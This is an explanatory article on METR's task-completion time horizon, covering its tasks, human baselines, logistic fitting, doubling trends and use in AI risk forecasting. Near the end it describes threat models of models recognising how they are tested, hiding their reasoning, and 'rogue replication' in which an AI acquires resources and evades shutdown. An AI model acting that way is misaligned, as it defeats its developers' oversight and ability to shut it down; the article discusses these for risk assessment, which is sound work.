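# METR's task-completion time horizon as a forecasting measure, and what happens if AI developers aim at it

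## What is a task-completion time horizon?

A task-completion time horizon measures an AI system's capability by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. A system with a time horizon of two hours has roughly an even chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person two hours. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, proposed the measure in March 2025 and has since published new models' horizons on a chart that plots them against release date. Among the best models released between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, and this steady growth made the chart famous well outside the field.

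METR stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. It split off from another AI safety non-profit in 2023 and had about 30 staff in Berkeley, California, in the spring of 2026, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. METR says its purpose is to find out whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free computing credit from them and needs their cooperation to test a model before its public release.

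### Benchmarks and agents

Researchers usually track AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks or questions. A system's score is the share it gets right. On most benchmarks, scores start low, but after a year or two the best models get nearly everything right, or as much as the benchmark's own errors allow. The benchmark is then said to be saturated, and it can no longer be used to tell a good model from a better one.

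In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, David Rein, a METR researcher who helped develop the time horizon, explained that to show how far AI had come since 2017, people had to compare an easy old benchmark with a hard new one and argue informally about how much harder the new one was. The time a person needs to complete a task offers a common scale. A language question typical of 2010s benchmarks takes a person a few seconds, while a difficult programming task takes hours.

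The systems themselves also changed. Early language models only continued a piece of text. An AI agent works through a task in many steps, opening files, running commands and using the results to choose its next action. It consists of an AI model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step, so METR always measures the two together. Because a poor scaffold can make a strong model look weak, METR's staff try the model on a small set of practice tasks before a full test and pick the scaffold that suits it. Sometimes they pick one that programmers use every day, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

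METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the blog post that announced the measure, said that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skill or knowledge needed for any single step. Rein gave an example: models could solve olympiad mathematics that very few people can solve, yet they often failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. A benchmark that grades tasks by how long they take is more likely to catch this weakness than one that grades questions by how few people can answer them, which will miss it.

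### The 50% and 80% horizons

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some are trivial, such as a multiple-choice question about which of four file names belongs to a shell script (a short program of system commands), which takes a person about three seconds. Another task takes 56 minutes and involves writing a program to convert data from one format to another, after inferring the conversion rules from example files. One of the longest tasks takes eight hours. The worker starts with a program that tests trading strategies against past prices and must make it run 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics processor, without breaking any of its functions.

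For most of these tasks, METR paid skilled people to make timed attempts, which it calls human baselines. It estimated the time for the rest. It then ran each AI agent on every task about eight times and automatically scored each run as a success or a failure. Agents did well on short tasks and badly on long ones, and their success rate fell gradually in between. METR fits a curve to each agent's results and reads the horizon off that curve.

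An agent's 50% time horizon is the time humans take to complete tasks that, on this curve, the agent has a 50% chance of completing. The 80% time horizon is defined the same way and is always shorter, because agents are more reliable on shorter tasks. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and its o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. For the models in the paper, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of only about 20 to 30 minutes.

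METR has changed its task suite, the fixed set of tasks on which it estimates horizons, twice since then. The original version was TH1. TH1.1 followed in January 2026 with more tasks, and TH2 followed in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the latest update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and some that are more open-ended. The definition of a horizon is the same, but its value depends on the suite, so figures from different versions are not automatically comparable.

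A model can complete tasks longer than its time horizon. OpenAI's o3 has a horizon of 110 minutes, but it completed several tasks that take people more than four hours and failed at some much shorter ones. People often take the horizon for a ceiling. *METR Time Horizons*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the method correctly but opens by saying, more loosely, that a model's figure comes from "the longest task that the model can complete".

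The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks, and an agent may always succeed at some tasks of that length and always fail at others. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. The average is therefore not much help to someone with a particular two-hour job. If GPT-5 always fails at that kind of job, running it ten times will not produce a solution. On the mixed tasks, a second attempt may well work, provided the user can tell a good result from a bad one.

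### Common misreadings

The most common mistake is to read the horizon as the time an AI can work on its own. The New York Times article comes close to this when it says people wanted to know how long agents could work before getting stuck. METR rejects this reading because the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, with human time only as the unit. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, defined the horizon more precisely in a January 2026 note for METR (2026) as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

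METR measures task length in serial time. It counts solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one problem and finish within the hour. Its typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. An agent that runs unattended for a weekend does not necessarily have a weekend-long horizon, since it may have spent the time on many small separate jobs.

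METR's tasks come almost entirely from three technical fields, and AI ability varies enormously between fields, so some people are wrong to read an eight-hour horizon as a sign that AI can do any job for a working day. Kwa reported that when METR applied the same method to other kinds of tasks, horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for tasks where the agent must use a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a model with a four-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of roughly two and a half to six minutes for screen work. He put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a late-2025 Anthropic model, for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

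Even within software, the tasks are cleaner than most paid work. They are self-contained, with complete instructions and results that a program can check. Most jobs involve other people, and much of what counts as doing them well can't be scored automatically. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task was novel or the environment kept changing, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks even when the tasks took humans the same time. The trend over the years was similar for messy and clean tasks, so messiness may affect estimates of the growth rate less than estimates of the level.

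The horizon refers to the working time of skilled people who are new to the task. The people who set METR's baselines have about five years of relevant experience on average, and METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, not someone who already knows the project. On a small set of real changes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times. At those ratios, two hours of a contractor's work would correspond to about 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's. The sample was small and the ratio surely differs between projects, but an employer who compares an agent's horizon with the hours of an established employee will overrate the agent considerably.

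Kwa also argued that people can't hand over all work shorter than the horizon to AI. Some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because a failure is harmful or hard to notice, and the 50% horizon gives little information about those tasks.

Finally, the numbers are much rougher than they look in headlines. METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and that it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the last one. He was more confident about the slope of the long-run trend. An error that makes every task look too long or too short shifts all the models' horizons together and barely changes the growth rate.

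### Reinforcement learning, verifiable tasks and Goodhart's law

How developers train their models will partly determine whether that slope stays informative. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely.

Reinforcement learning needs a great many scored attempts, so it works best on verifiable tasks, those whose results a program can check quickly and automatically. Programming and mathematics are natural targets because a program can run tests on code or compare an answer with the known one. Epoch AI made this point when it found that faster recent progress was concentrated in those two fields. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a promising research direction, an example Newsroom America gives, because nobody may know for months whether the choice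 was good.

METR designed its original tasks to be verifiable. Rein said METR chose them because it sees the gravest risks in software, cybersecurity and AI research, because developers concentrate on these fields, and because checking a program by machine is far easier than judging whether a short story is good. He accepted the objection that this overstates what AI can do elsewhere, though he thought methods that work in these fields might transfer to others fairly easily. The choice also means that METR measures models on the same kind of tasks that developers use to train them. Kwa pointed out that anything a program can grade can also become a training exercise.

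Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop measuring well once people optimise for it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. If a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they finish, they will soon cut calls short, and the manager can no longer tell from the count how many customers got help.

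A developer could raise a model's time horizon by making the model better at software work in general, and the higher number would then reflect a real improvement. It could also train the model heavily on exercises that resemble METR's tasks, and the number might then rise faster than the model's ability. Developers already have an incentive to raise their scores, and The Star reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to outdo each other's. METR built the measure so that people could extrapolate its trend and plan ahead. What happens to the number, and to forecasts based on it, if developers set out to raise it?

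## How does METR calculate a time horizon?

METR reads an agent's horizon off a curve that relates its success rate on a set of tasks to the time people need for them. It then fits a line through the horizons of the best models from several years to get a growth rate. Kwa and colleagues presented the procedure in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Every step involves choices, and a few can change a single model's horizon by a third or more.

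### The tasks

The 170 tasks of TH1, the original suite, come from three sources. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 of them, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. Each has written instructions, some starting files and a program that scores the result, and an agent can do it by typing commands and editing text. METR mostly chose realistic jobs that someone with a few years of experience could do, whereas many benchmark designers look for the hardest problems they can find.

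RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, each with a fixed length of eight hours. In one, the worker gets a language model whose table of word representations is scrambled and must recover as much of the model's performance as possible. In another, the worker makes a training program run as fast as possible without changing its behaviour.

METR wrote the other 66 tasks itself because HCAST was too hard for early models. GPT-3 scored zero on it and GPT-3.5 about 1%, so the trend could not have reached back to 2019 without easier tasks. The new tasks are single steps of a programmer's work that take between one and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files most likely contains a password. METR wrote 71 before seeing how any model did on them, then dropped five that more than one person had failed. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged a gap between these tasks and HCAST,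 where most tasks take longer than four minutes. The suite therefore measures horizons of around a minute poorly.

METR keeps most of the tasks private so that they don't end up in training data. About 15% of the tasks in TH1.1, the expanded suite of January 2026, are public, and METR asks developers not to train on them.

### Timing people

For TH1, METR collected more than 800 human baselines, which took 2,529 hours in total. Contractors did the HCAST tasks in the same software environment as the agents, while METR recorded their screens and audio to deter cheating. They tried to reach a target score and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other contractors' times. On RE-Bench, people instead had eight hours to score as high as they could, and METR set the pass mark at the average score of those who worked seven to nine hours. Participants could use AI tools, so the pass mark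 may be a little high. METR's own employees did the very short tasks in a web application that timed them precisely, since the usual set-up adds a few seconds to tens of seconds to the recorded time.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Completion times are lopsided because a few people take very long, and Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicted agents' success better than the ordinary average. According to METR, using the ordinary average would make the times about 25% longer.

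METR leaves out failed human attempts. Only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. Many of the failures seemed to have little to do with the task, such as when the contractor lacked the right expertise, got bored, or guessed quickly because the pay scheme rewarded moving on to an easier job. But if someone works on a task for six hours and fails, that is some evidence that the task is long. Leaving such cases out makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, which lowers the agents' horizons. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with the failures included, horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

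The same failures make it hard to estimate a person's own time horizon. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the contractors, whom they had paid for up to eight hours a task, and got a horizon of only about an hour and a half. They considered this figure artificially low because of how they paid people.

When METR has no usable human time for a task, an expert or researcher estimates its length. TH1 had 21 such tasks. For TH1.1, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share at 29% and says the other tasks typically had about four human attempts each. In a March 2026 note on its modelling choices, METR calculated that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. A "two-hour" task with one human baseline could easily be a one-hour or a four-hour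 task.

METR's staff watched 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

### Running and scoring the agents

The agent gets the same instructions and tools as the people. METR originally ran each agent about eight times on every task and says it now runs it six times. Each run has a limit on time and on the amount of text the agent may process. An agent uses the same scaffold on every task except the very short ones, which need only a simple prompt. A full test involves about a thousand runs. They could finish in a day, but the process usually takes one to two weeks because the software breaks, some tasks need repair, and staff check suspicious runs for cheating.

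Many tasks are scored pass or fail. On tasks with graded scores, the agent passes if it reaches the human target score or, in RE-Bench, the average human score. Kwa and colleagues also tried using the graded scores directly. This gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, a horizon of nearly two hours, about twice its official figure. They thought this overstated recent models' abilities, because averaging half marks on a task is far easier for an agent than matching a person half the time.

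GPT-2 could not take in enough text at once to work with the scaffold, so METR gave it a score of zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task. This is a safe assumption because the much stronger GPT-3 also scored zero on them.

### Fitting the curve

An agent tends to succeed or fail at similar tasks together. HCAST, for example, has a family of tasks that involve creating crossword puzzles of different sizes, and an agent that can make one can probably make several. To keep large families from dominating the result, METR weights each task in a family of *n* tasks by 1/√*n*, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a single task instead of 16 times. In TH1.1, the tasks fall into 79 families of 1 to 20 tasks each. Removing the weighting changes the horizons by less than 10%.

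METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to each agent's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here *p* is the probability that the agent completes a task, *t* is how long the task takes a human, and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope, *β*, is positive and determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and log is the natural logarithm. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel, so *p* is σ(0), which is one half.

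The formula is easier to use when written as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure: p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β.

OpenAI's o3 has a 50% horizon of 110 minutes in the original paper. Suppose its 80% horizon is a fifth of that, or 22 minutes, in the middle of the range Kwa and colleagues reported for the ratio between the two. The curve puts the odds of success on a t-minute task at (110 / t)^β. An 80% success rate means odds of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so 5^β = 4 and β = ln 4 / ln 5 ≈ 0.86. For a 15-minute task the odds are (110 / 15)^0.86 ≈ 5.6, a success rate of about 85%. For an eight-hour task they are (110 / 480)^0.86 ≈ 0.28, a success rate of about 22%. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds by about 0.55.

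METR estimates *h* and *β* by picking the pair of values that makes the observed passes and failures most probable, after applying the family weights. It can then calculate the horizon for any success rate *p* as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), which at 80% is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The method resembles item response theory, which is used in many school and university tests and estimates each question's difficulty from who gets it right. METR instead sets a task's difficulty to the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. The horizon is therefore in minutes or hours, and one agent's horizon doesn't change when METR tests another.

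The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so an agent's results on tasks of one length affect its estimated success rate at every other length. If an agent gets better at very hard tasks, its 80% horizon can fall, because the curve flattens. Failures on very easy tasks also flatten it. METR recalculated the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, counting every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The model's 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its results, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

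### Confidence intervals

METR also estimates how much a horizon depends on the particular tasks in the suite and on luck in the runs. It uses a bootstrap, redrawing its data at random many times and recalculating the horizon each time. It first draws task families, allowing repeats, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons is the confidence interval.

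These intervals have usually extended about a factor of two in each direction. They are much wider for the strongest models, because a model that passes almost every task leaves few failures from which to estimate where its success rate falls. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12, and no task in the suite takes longer than about 30 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally. METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on the version of the suite it used for Opus 4.6.

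The bootstrap treats the human times as exact, so the published intervals are too narrow. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in the human times, the intervals widened by 14%.

### The trend line

To estimate the trend, Kwa and colleagues used the 12 models in their data that were among the best when they came out. They fitted a straight line by ordinary least squares to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that the horizon multiplies by the same factor over equal periods. If *b* is the slope per day, the doubling time is log 2 / *b* days.

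The horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240 days. That is growth of about 3.4-fold a year, or between about 2.9-fold and 4.6-fold across the interval. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. The fitted line accounted for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while curves for linear or hyperbolic growth fitted badly.

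The earliest points are rougher. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR tested the closest models still available and plotted them at the original models' release dates.

### From TH1 to TH1.1

By late 2025 the best models could complete most of the tasks in TH1, and METR replaced it in January 2026 with TH1.1. The new version added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15, and changed 53 others by rewriting the task, revising the human completion time, or both. METR said the tasks it changed or removed had generally been confusing, easy to cheat on, or wrongly scored.

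| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in total | 170 | 228 |
| From HCAST | 97 | 157 |
| From RE-Bench | 7 | 5 |
| Very short tasks | 66 | 66 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, tasks with human baselines | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

The additional long tasks narrowed the confidence intervals for strong models. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimated horizon under TH1 and 2.3 times under TH1.1. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks, and it estimated how long the other 26 would take people.

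METR also changed the software that runs the tests, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute. To isolate the effect, it ran five models on the old tasks under both. o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria, perhaps because its scaffold suited them better. METR attributed most of the overall change to the new tasks and chance, and only a small part to the new software.

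Those overall changes were large for some models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 from 2023 fell by 35% and 57%. Because older models' horizons fell and newer models' horizons rose, the trend line since 2023 became steeper. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had never set a strict rule for choosing them.

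The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, the figure METR had reached under TH1 after adding newer models to the original 12. This agreement is weaker evidence than a full retest would have given, because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite and kept their old horizons in the new trend line.

### The regularization mistake and other modelling choices

In March 2026 METR found a mistake in its curve fitting. Its software had been using regularization, a common technique that penalises extreme values in a fitted model. The penalty grew with the square of *β*, which made the fitted curves flatter than the data supported.

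A flatter curve raises the 50% horizon of a strong model and lowers that of a weak one. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so most of the evidence comes from tasks shorter than its 50% horizon, and a curve that falls more gently reaches 50% at a longer task length. For a weak model, most of the evidence comes from tasks longer than its 50% horizon, so the effect is reversed. The 80% horizon falls in both cases. METR made the penalty that flattens the curve negligible on 3 March 2026, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The correction had a smaller effect on the 50% horizons of older models and a larger one on their 80% horizons.

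The mistake led METR to check other choices it could reasonably have made differently, using Opus 4.6 as the most sensitive case. Among about ten alternative curves, one that used a single slope for all models, instead of a separate slope for each, best predicted results on task families that METR had left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian later confirmed its advantage and improved on it with a more flexible curve. Across the reasonable alternatives, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 35%, and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%.

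The choice of tasks mattered at least as much. When METR used only the private tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. Almost all of the difference came from four public RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time and Opus 4.5 no more than half the time. Anthropic told METR that Opus 4.6 had not trained on these tasks, which could have explained the gap, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks that involve optimising a program. METR's explanation was that a few tasks can have a large effect on one model's horizon, which seems right given how few long tasks there are.

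Errors in the human times probably make the strongest models look somewhat better than they are. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high than too low, because overestimating a task's time moves it up the list. METR tested this by adding more noise to the human times, measuring how much the horizons rose, and extrapolating back to zero noise. It estimated that the best models' 50% horizons would be about 30% lower without the noise, but it could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. Capping all tasks at eight hours lowered those horizons by only 10% to 15%. This bias and the one from leaving out failed attempts work in opposite directions, and nobody has shown which is larger.

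Most of the alternative calculations METR tried gave lower 50% horizons for recent models, but the results generally stayed within the published intervals. METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and those intervals already account for it.

### Why the slope is more certain than any single horizon

Many errors shift all the models' horizons together, because the models take the same tasks. If an error multiplies every horizon *h* by the same factor *c*, every point on the log-scale chart shifts by the same distance, since log(c × h) = log c + log h, and the line keeps its slope.

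The wide range of the data also makes the estimated growth rate less sensitive to errors in individual horizons. From GPT-2's two seconds to o3's 110 minutes, the horizon grew 3,300-fold, or almost 12 doublings. A factor-of-two error in one of these horizons would be serious for anyone who wanted to know what o3 can do, but it is only one doubling out of 12 and changes the estimated growth rate by less than a tenth. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of human times gave a similar result. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times moved individual horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

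Errors that grow with the length of the task are more serious, because they raise the newest models' time horizons relative to the oldest models' and so change the slope of the trend. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human baselines. If METR's estimates of how long those tasks take people are consistently too high or too low, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler pointed out that METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, who finish faster. The public data aren't enough to check this. The slope since 2023 is also less certain than the slope since 2019, because it covers about half as many doublings, and the move to TH1.1 alone shortened the post-2023 doubling time by a fifth.

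For long-range forecasts, an error in the slope also matters more than an error in any one horizon. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. With a doubling time of 218 days, a model would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, about 4.8 years after o1's release. That date would be only 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, but 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

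## Why was it built to be extrapolated, and which decisions use it?

METR proposed the time horizon to help people anticipate dangerous AI capabilities. Safeguards take time to prepare, so developers and governments need some idea of what models will be able to do in a year or two. Scores on a single benchmark help little because benchmarks saturate quickly, whereas a trend in how long tasks take humans can continue when researchers switch to a harder set of tasks. When METR announced the measure, it said it hoped to influence "AI benchmarks, forecasts, and risk management".

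### Lead time and forecasts

Rein told AXRP that METR's main worry is that AI systems will take over most of the work of AI research. Developers improve their models with computing power, data and skilled labour. If AI supplied the labour, progress could become so fast that a company's safety checks stopped working before anyone noticed. A much stronger model might recognise how its developers test it, or hide its real reasoning behind harmless-looking notes. Rein conceded that none of this may happen, because even a vast supply of AI researchers might run short of computing power or data.

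The growth rate strongly affects when a company has to start preparing. Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to develop, and the company needs it before its models reach a horizon of 20 hours. If horizons double every seven months, they grow about sixfold in 18 months, so the work has to start when the best model's horizon is about 3 hours 20 minutes. If they double every four months, which Rein tentatively thought was the better guess for recent models, they grow about 23-fold, and the work has to start at 53 minutes.

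A company could try to do without forecasts by setting a tripwire, a capability level some way below the dangerous one, and acting when a model reaches it. But it would still have to decide how far below to set it, which depends on how fast models improve. It would also have to notice when a model reached it. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that automates research and development (R&D). In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July had been low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, so whether they had was still open to dispute almost four months later.

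Rein called forecasting "really, really hard" and said METR puts much of its effort into working out how good AI systems are now, which its own staff disagree about. He had once doubted that plotting time horizons against calendar time would show a regular trend, because he thought progress depended on arbitrary events such as which companies Nvidia chose to supply with chips. When the trend turned out to be regular, he came to see it as closer to an economic model than a benchmark result, with competing firms putting ever more money and computing power into training. Spending cannot grow exponentially forever, which is a reason to expect the trend to slow.

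### A unit that outlasts the tasks

Most benchmarks cover a narrow range of difficulty. METR pointed out that a percentage score is hard to extrapolate when a benchmark's questions cluster at a few levels of difficulty, or when some of them are impossible. The score may barely move for a year, jump when models reach the next cluster, and then stop at a ceiling nobody knew about in advance. Forecasters have predicted scores on particular benchmarks from trends in computing power, but no such forecast can go past 100%.

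To see whether human time would also work as a measure on other tasks, Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a widely used public benchmark of real repairs to open-source software. Its makers had asked engineers to estimate how long each repair would take. Horizons again grew exponentially, but they doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

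Kwa and colleagues suspected that the time estimates caused the difference. The engineers had estimated times for someone who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. A newcomer needs those hours too, and they make up a larger share of a short task than of a long one. The estimates therefore make the easy tasks look too short, which lowers weak models' horizons more than strong models' and steepens the trend. The trend stayed exponential when the tasks changed, but its growth rate depended on how people had defined the time. The move from TH1 to TH1.1 showed that the choice of tasks matters too.

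The measure also has a practical limit. Human time has no maximum, but somebody has to write the long tasks and find out how long they take. When Claude Opus 4.6 led the chart, Fox wrote in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, a guide for policymakers, that the rising cost of building and checking longer tasks would make it hard for METR to keep up.

Errors in the level of the horizons shift forecast dates less than errors in the slope. METR estimated that even a tenfold error in level would move a date by only about two years. That is a small error for someone planning for the 2030s but a very large one for a company deciding what to do before its next model.

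### Design choices that help forecasting

Rein said that Ben West, one of the project's two leaders, drew the first version of the chart in December 2024 using only that year's models, and found that horizons doubled about every four months. The team then wrote the very short tasks to find out how far back the trend went. These tasks are steps from real programming work, so the shortest and longest tasks involve the same kind of activity. That would not have been true of existing easy tests, such as school mathematics problems.

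METR also did not pick tasks because current models failed them. The makers of two well-known benchmarks, HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, did filter their questions this way, using the best models of the time. Such a test is hard when it appears, but its questions reflect the weak spots of a few particular models, and any comparison with people is biased against the AI. When the next model lacks those weak spots, its score can jump without much change in general ability. Kwa and colleagues objected to the biased comparison with people. That avoiding this filter also helps forecasting is an inference from their objection.

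The reliability level stays the same for every model too. If it varied, a longer horizon could mean either that a model can do longer tasks or that it was held to a lower success rate. Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure horizons at a 95% success rate with any confidence.

Some benchmarks are meant to be optimised. In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million customer film ratings, ranked teams on a public leaderboard, and offered a million dollars to the first team that could predict ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. Netflix wanted better software, so it wanted contestants to do everything they could to raise their scores. METR offers no training data or prize, and it runs the tests itself. Its chart is closer in purpose to the Keeling Curve, the long record of carbon dioxide in the air, although publishing METR's chart does rank the companies.

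METR keeps most of its tasks private and asks developers not to train on the rest. It does not appear to have asked them to avoid training towards the measure itself, for instance by building thousands of similar practice tasks.

### Earlier versions of the idea

In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing power it would take to match the human brain, and Ajeya Cotra drafted a forecast of AI timelines. Both reports used task length to think about when AI might transform the economy. According to Kwa and colleagues, the resulting framework related the computing power used to train a model to the "effective horizon length" of the tasks it would need to perform to have transformative effects. Forecasters had to assume that length because nobody had measured how model performance varied with it.

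Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, but writers disagree about exactly what qualifies. In his 2023 essay *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo proposed a series of thresholds based on time. He calls a system a "*t*-AGI" if it outperforms most knowledgeable people who have an amount of time *t* to do the task. A one-month AGI, for example, has to beat people who get a month.

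METR's footnote calls its measure similar to Ngo's, but the two differ greatly. Ngo's definition covers most tasks, while METR's horizon covers software and research tasks that a program can score. Ngo also compares the AI with people who have a fixed amount of time, whereas METR tests whether it finishes a task that took people that long. Kwa and colleagues therefore warn that a model with a one-month horizon on their tasks would not be a one-month AGI. They add that it might still be very capable in general, because AI abilities in different areas have improved together in the past.

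### Why one month?

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a horizon of one working month, which is 167 hours, or a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year. They counted working hours because people can't work around the clock. They chose a month partly because Ngo had argued that a one-month AGI would surpass people at writing large software applications, founding companies and making new scientific discoveries. The other reason was that many new employees start to be useful after roughly a month, because they have learned how their employer does things. An AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn the same way, and could then take on work that depends on background knowledge. Kwa and colleagues could not rule out that such a system would transform society or be capable of catastrophic harm, even at a 50% success rate.

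A horizon of 167 hours is about 91 times o3's 110 minutes, or 6.5 doublings. At 207 days each, those doublings would take about three years and eight months from o3's release in April 2025, ending in late 2028. The paper's central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval of about two years. The paper's date is later because Kwa and colleagues extrapolated from the fitted line, and o3 was well above it. If doublings take four months, the same calculation gives mid-2027. They projected a similar date from the 2024–2025 trend, but had little confidence in a trend based on seven models.

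The two-year interval covers only errors in the data and the fitting. Kwa and colleagues thought that most of the uncertainty lay elsewhere, in whether the trend would change and whether results on their tasks would carry over to real work. They discussed several ways the trend might change:

- Training models to act as agents might speed it up, or might already have given a one-time boost.
- Developers had increased training compute at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2 and might be unable to do so again within five years.
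- AI systems would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, shortening the remaining time to one month.
- An AI that could do everything experts can would have an infinite horizon, because no task would be too long for it. The trend would have to become faster than exponential before then.

So the extrapolation is least trustworthy from tens of hours upwards, which is also the range where METR expects the risks to grow.

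### How METR uses the trend to judge risk

METR itself has made the most direct use of the extrapolation. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) calls its 2025 work on GPT-5 a "big step forward" in judging whether a new or near-future model could lead to a catastrophic loss of control. METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to be dangerous. Its report on a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), shows how the argument works.

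METR considered two developments that could come before an AI takeover. One is AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold. The other is "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires and keeps the resources it needs to run independently of people, and evades shutdown. Both could happen inside a company before it releases a model, so METR tried to estimate an upper limit on what OpenAI might develop over the following six months.

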